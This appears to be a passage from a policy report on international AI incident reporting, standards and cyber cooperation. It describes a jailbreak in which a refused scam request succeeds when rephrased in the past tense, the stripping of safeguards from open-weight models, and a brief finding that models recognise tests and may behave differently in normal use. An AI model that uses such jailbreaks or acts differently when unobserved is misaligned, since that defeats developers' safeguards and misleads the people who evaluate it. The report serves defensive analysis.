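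In the camera case, the misreading was an accident because the pedestrian did not intend to deceive anyone. However, a person with a grudge could print a neighbour's number plate on a shirt and walk past the camera on purpose. The harm would be the same and the 29 answers could be nearly identical, but others might learn the trick from the published report.

The framework partly accounts for attackers, with a category for intentional misuse and an optional question about how to reproduce the incident. But it has no question about how many people know of a weakness or which other products share it, so the objection holds on the points that matter most for disclosure.

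McGregor and Grosse suggest that the OECD could either state that the framework does not cover security incidents or add questions that apply only to them. They lean towards adding questions, which would preserve the common core. They also suggest that organisations using the framework could flag security cases and handle them separately, with a clear way to transfer a report when an apparent accident reveals a vulnerability. They do not want the security questions to apply to every incident, because details of an attack are irrelevant when a robot injures a worker by accident.

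### Adoption by late 2026

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, has made the most concrete use of the OECD's work. In March 2026 it published two parts of a technical specification for exchanging incident reports. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) uses the OECD's definitions of an incident, a hazard, a serious hazard and a disaster, but the EU's definition of a serious incident. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) converts the 29 criteria into a data record that computers can exchange. The same seven items are compulsory, along with a version number.

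The conversion has flaws. ETSI's list of severity levels contains "incident" twice and omits "disaster", and its list of AI tasks omits "content generation", the obvious category for a deepfake. Users can type their own answers, but free text is harder to count, which defeats part of the purpose.

ETSI also found a basic difference between the needs of safety and security, and it lists a third part called a "Security Container". That closely resembles the extension McGregor and Grosse proposed. ETSI cites other work by McGregor, so a connection is plausible, though many security specialists had the same need. None of the 33 background references in Part 2 is a CLTC publication.

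In August 2025, McGregor and Grosse reported that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was considering building on the framework.

The EU matters more for compulsory reporting. Under its AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted. The European Commission's draft guidance on these duties stresses alignment with the OECD's monitor and framework, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Aligning the forms would help, but the EU and the OECD would still define "serious" differently.

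Specialists do not fully agree either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that proposals for reporting systems differ and sometimes conflict in their design and goals. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries met in London to discuss serious incidents, three weeks after an OECD workshop on the subject in Paris. The Future Society's summary of the London meeting, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, describes definitions of AI incidents as still "inconsistent and unclear". Participants disagreed about whether to count near misses, deliberate misuse and diffuse effects such as mass job losses. The OECD's definitions class near misses as hazards and include misuse. They are much less clear about job losses, which might count as harm to communities or might be the result of AI working as intended.

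The newest political commitment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Macron said the participants had committed to sharing alerts better after serious incidents. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes tangible results on incident reporting as urgent but sets no deadlines, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth.

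Shared alerts would go beyond what the OECD has built. The monitor records an incident only after journalists have written about it, and the reporting form can be used to describe an event well but doesn't ensure that anyone receives the description quickly. An alert system also needs a common threshold, so that a company in Canada and a regulator in France agree on when to send an alert. The OECD's definition of a serious incident is an obvious candidate, but three of the six signatory countries belong to the EU, where the AI Act already defines the term differently.

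## Contributions to other international forums

CLTC researchers contributed to a report for the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which dates from 2018. The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that brings together governments, companies and civil society, hosts this initiative. It is separate from the Paris Call of November 2026, which came almost two years after the researchers' contribution.

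### Cyber policy as a model for AI

In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) asked what governments could learn about the hostile use of AI from two decades of international cyber policy. Pablo Rice, who heads the Forum's programme on cyberspace and emerging technology, and Charlotte Lindsey Curtet, an independent adviser to the Forum, wrote the report for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. They list CLTC among 14 contributing organisations, which also include Microsoft, Interpol and the UN's disarmament research institute. The contributors named under CLTC are Nada Madkour and Krystal Jackson, both non-resident research fellows at the time.

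The authors drew heavily on five workshops with experts between December 2024 and February 2025. They also surveyed 50 people from 20 countries, mainly in Europe and North America. They caution that the findings may not match every contributor's exact views, so readers can tell from the list that Madkour and Jackson took part, but not which points they made or accepted. The Forum has no power to bind governments or companies, so its report could at most inform the discussion at the summit. Microsoft, Trend Micro and WithSecure contributed to the work and helped to fund it. All three sell security products and could benefit from the investment in AI-based cyber defence that the authors call for.

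The argument starts from a judgement about attackers. In the short term, the workshop experts expected them to keep the same aims and targets but to work faster and strike more often. There would also be more of them, because AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. If that is right, governments can adapt much of what they already have. Rice and Lindsey Curtet propose five steps for each new risk:

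1. Check whether an existing cybersecurity framework covers the risk.
2. Assess how well that framework deals with it.
3. Identify the gaps, and whether changes to the framework could fill them.
4. Compare the cost of adapting the framework with the cost of building a new one.
5. Choose between the two and plan the work.

Several cybersecurity practices look ready to carry over to AI. UN members have agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, including exchanging information and helping each other prosecute criminal uses of technology. Governments also name contact points so that they can ask each other about a suspicious incident before the dispute escalates. Incident-response teams in different countries co-operate through standing networks, and many jurisdictions have made breach reporting compulsory rather than voluntary. For AI, Rice and Lindsey Curtet also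 give priority to having developers disclose how people misuse their models.

They acknowledge the original's weaknesses. UN negotiations took years and often produced norms that nobody can enforce, and governments still struggle to prove who was behind an attack. Disclosure of software flaws is also inconsistent, and some people sell unpatched flaws on the "zero-day market" instead of reporting them to the maker.

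### When a flaw has no patch

Disclosure is a good test of the comparison because it depends on both technical facts and goodwill. In an ordinary case, a researcher discovers that a malicious web page can take over a browser and privately tells the browser's maker. The company's engineers reproduce the problem, find the faulty code, rewrite it and send out an update. The researcher publishes the details once users have had time to install it.

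Now suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to write a scam message, but answers if the user asks how people wrote such messages in the past. The first step works much as before, and the user can report the trick. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that Newman helped to write, says that several AI developers pay rewards for such reports (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Engineers can usually reproduce the problem, although a chatbot may not give the same answer every time.

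The comparison no longer holds when they look for the cause. A model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numerical settings, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output, so there may be no faulty line of code to rewrite. The company can train the model to refuse questions in the past tense, but the same request might still succeed in a language that was rare in the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate. It is therefore better to think of a chatbot fix as reducing the risk, and someone has to keep measuring that risk.

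A fix can be easier or much harder to deliver for a chatbot than for a browser. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for every user at once. But if the company has released the model's weights, the settings needed to run a copy, it cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Publishing details of a flaw is also riskier for chatbots. Separately developed models can share weaknesses, so a trick that works on one chatbot may work on others, whereas details of a repaired browser flaw mainly endanger people who haven't updated.

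The private channel for reports and the habit of warning the maker first therefore carry over to AI, but the promise that an update closes the problem does not. The old process still suits ordinary software flaws, including those in the login pages and databases around a chatbot and those that attackers find with AI. But even for these flaws, waiting for users to update gives less protection than it did. *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace*, the Paris Peace Forum's July 2026 follow-up, describes attackers using AI to turn security patches into working attacks, which has cut the time between disclosure and attack from weeks to days or hours.

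### Why shared data do not join up

The follow-up is much less reassuring than the 2025 report. For the earlier report, Rice and Lindsey Curtet relied partly on disclosures from Google and OpenAI, whose analysts had seen AI make attackers somewhat more productive but had seen no new kinds of attack. Rice and Curtet thought the evidence did not warrant alarm, though they warned that this could change quickly. By July 2026 the Paris Peace Forum was describing AI misuse as "industrial-scale". It cited a British government test in which a model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help in three of ten attempts. The network had no live defenders, so the test is weak evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

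The experts of 2025 were broadly right about the kinds of crime to expect, but they overestimated how much time defenders would have to prepare. Interpol's contribution to the follow-up describes AI as accelerating existing criminal markets such as phishing and ransomware, not as a separate category of threat.

The change is hard to measure. The Forum cites an industry estimate that AI-enabled operations by hostile groups rose by about 89% in 2025, but says there is no agreed standard for marking a cyber incident as AI-related.

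Sharing more data would not solve this by itself. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware and breaks into a hospital's network with it. The chatbot's developer can see the requests but usually not whether the malware worked. A network security firm may see the stolen files leaving the hospital, and the firm protecting the hospital's computers sees the malware run, but neither can normally tell that AI wrote it. The three sets of records use different formats and timescales, and nothing in them links the chatbot conversation to the break-in. The OECD's reporting form has the same problem because it requires an answer about the AI system's role, which the hospital may be unable to give.

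The Forum and the General Purpose AI Policy Lab lead work on an annual index that combines information AI companies, security firms and others already publish or choose to contribute. The Forum planned the first edition for November 2026. The index is meant to show how the threat is changing overall, because it is often impossible to prove that AI played a part in a single case. CLTC is not among the partners whose statements appear in the paper, and none of the paper's 13 references is a CLTC publication.

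### The International AI Safety Report

Newman's role is clearer in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is the second edition of a series that began with the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. The 2026 edition covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and concentrates on risks that arise from their most advanced abilities. It draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it predates the British test.

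Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and is ultimately responsible for the text. Newman is one of 24 people in the writing group, which works under two lead writers and three chapter leads. Bengio and colleagues do not say who wrote which passage, so none of the findings below can be credited to her. Her listed affiliation is the University of California, Berkeley, with no mention of CLTC.

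Outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, representatives of industry and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the OECD, the EU and the UN, nominate the panel's members. The published list of nominating countries, which may be incomplete, includes China but not the United States. The writers consider all the comments and use those they find appropriate.

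Governments have less control over the report than over OECD texts, because the panel offers only technical feedback and the writing team has full discretion over the content. A member of the writing group may therefore have a more direct say in the final wording than a member of an OECD expert group. But the report has no official force, and governments are free to ignore it.

The report also recommends no policy. Bengio and colleagues see their task as setting out the evidence for governments that face an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. How much risk to accept in the meantime is a political question. Avoiding that question probably also makes the report easier for countries with very different AI policies to support.

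The central finding on risk management is that no one has verified most of what companies have written about their practices. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing serious risks from their most advanced models. Many of these frameworks rely on "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer adds security measures or holds back the release. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models had crossed such a threshold.

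The frameworks are hard to compare, even when they use the same words. OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls for models at its "high" level, while Meta will not release models at its "high" level. Companies also rarely set numerical risk limits like those used in aviation and nuclear power, and outsiders have no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently in normal use, which weakens the tests behind these decisions.

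Incident data could show whether the safeguards work in practice, but Bengio and colleagues found too little reporting and monitoring to judge how much current practices reduce risk or how consistently companies apply them. Developers often do not share what they know about problems that arose during development. New rules in the EU and California require some incident reports, but it is too early to assess their effects. Bengio and colleagues cite the OECD's reporting framework as a way to make reporting more effective.

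The report's more than 1,100 references also include at least two CLTC publications. One, by Deepika Raman, Madkour, Newman and others, recommends thresholds for intolerable AI risks. The report cites it when explaining how such thresholds work and when discussing doubts about their robustness. The other is CLTC's risk-management standards profile for general-purpose AI, which the report cites as an example of a framework. Newman co-wrote both publications, so the citations are not fully independent recognition of CLTC's work.

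### Standards, talks and consultations

Newman's CNAS biography also lists her as a member of a working group on how organisations should govern AI, run by the IEEE, an international engineering association. The topic is close to her earlier writing on putting AI principles into practice. According to IEEE (2026), the project began in February 2020 and its chair is Gary Marchant. The IEEE's board approved the text six years later, and IEEE SA, the association's standards arm, lists it as 2863-2026.

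The standard combines principles for an organisation's governing body, processes for applying them, and case studies that show how to use those processes, including when two principles conflict. For instance, a bank that wants to explain its lending decisions fully may also have to protect its customers' privacy. The IEEE can adopt such a text without any government's approval, but as a "recommended practice" it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Newman's only recorded contribution is her membership, and the biography gives no dates for it, so she may have left before the board's vote.

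According to the same biography, Newman has spoken at the UN's AI for Good Global Summit and at a roundtable on AI governance at the World Government Summit, an annual event in Dubai. The biography does not include the dates or texts of the talks. Both events bring officials together with companies and researchers, but neither makes rules. The invitations show interest in Newman's research, but they are not evidence that any government acted on it.

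CLTC has also worked with international bodies as an institution. Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* describes partnerships with technology diplomats from 25 countries and with a World Economic Forum council on cybersecurity. CLTC and the council ran a joint project, Cybersecurity Futures 2025, to shape a research and policy agenda that different countries could use, though the Forum can only publicise such an agenda and has no power to make countries adopt it.

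CLTC may have answered UN, EU or G7 consultations in 2025 and 2026, but no such submissions are easy to find in public. Barrett sent a comparable document to NIST, an American agency. *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI)* addresses the agency's work under a presidential order on AI and lists Newman as a second contact. It deals in part with synthetic content from models whose weights are widely available, and Barrett aimed to offer specific, actionable information. NIST influences the OECD's work, so advice to the agency can also have effects outside the United States.
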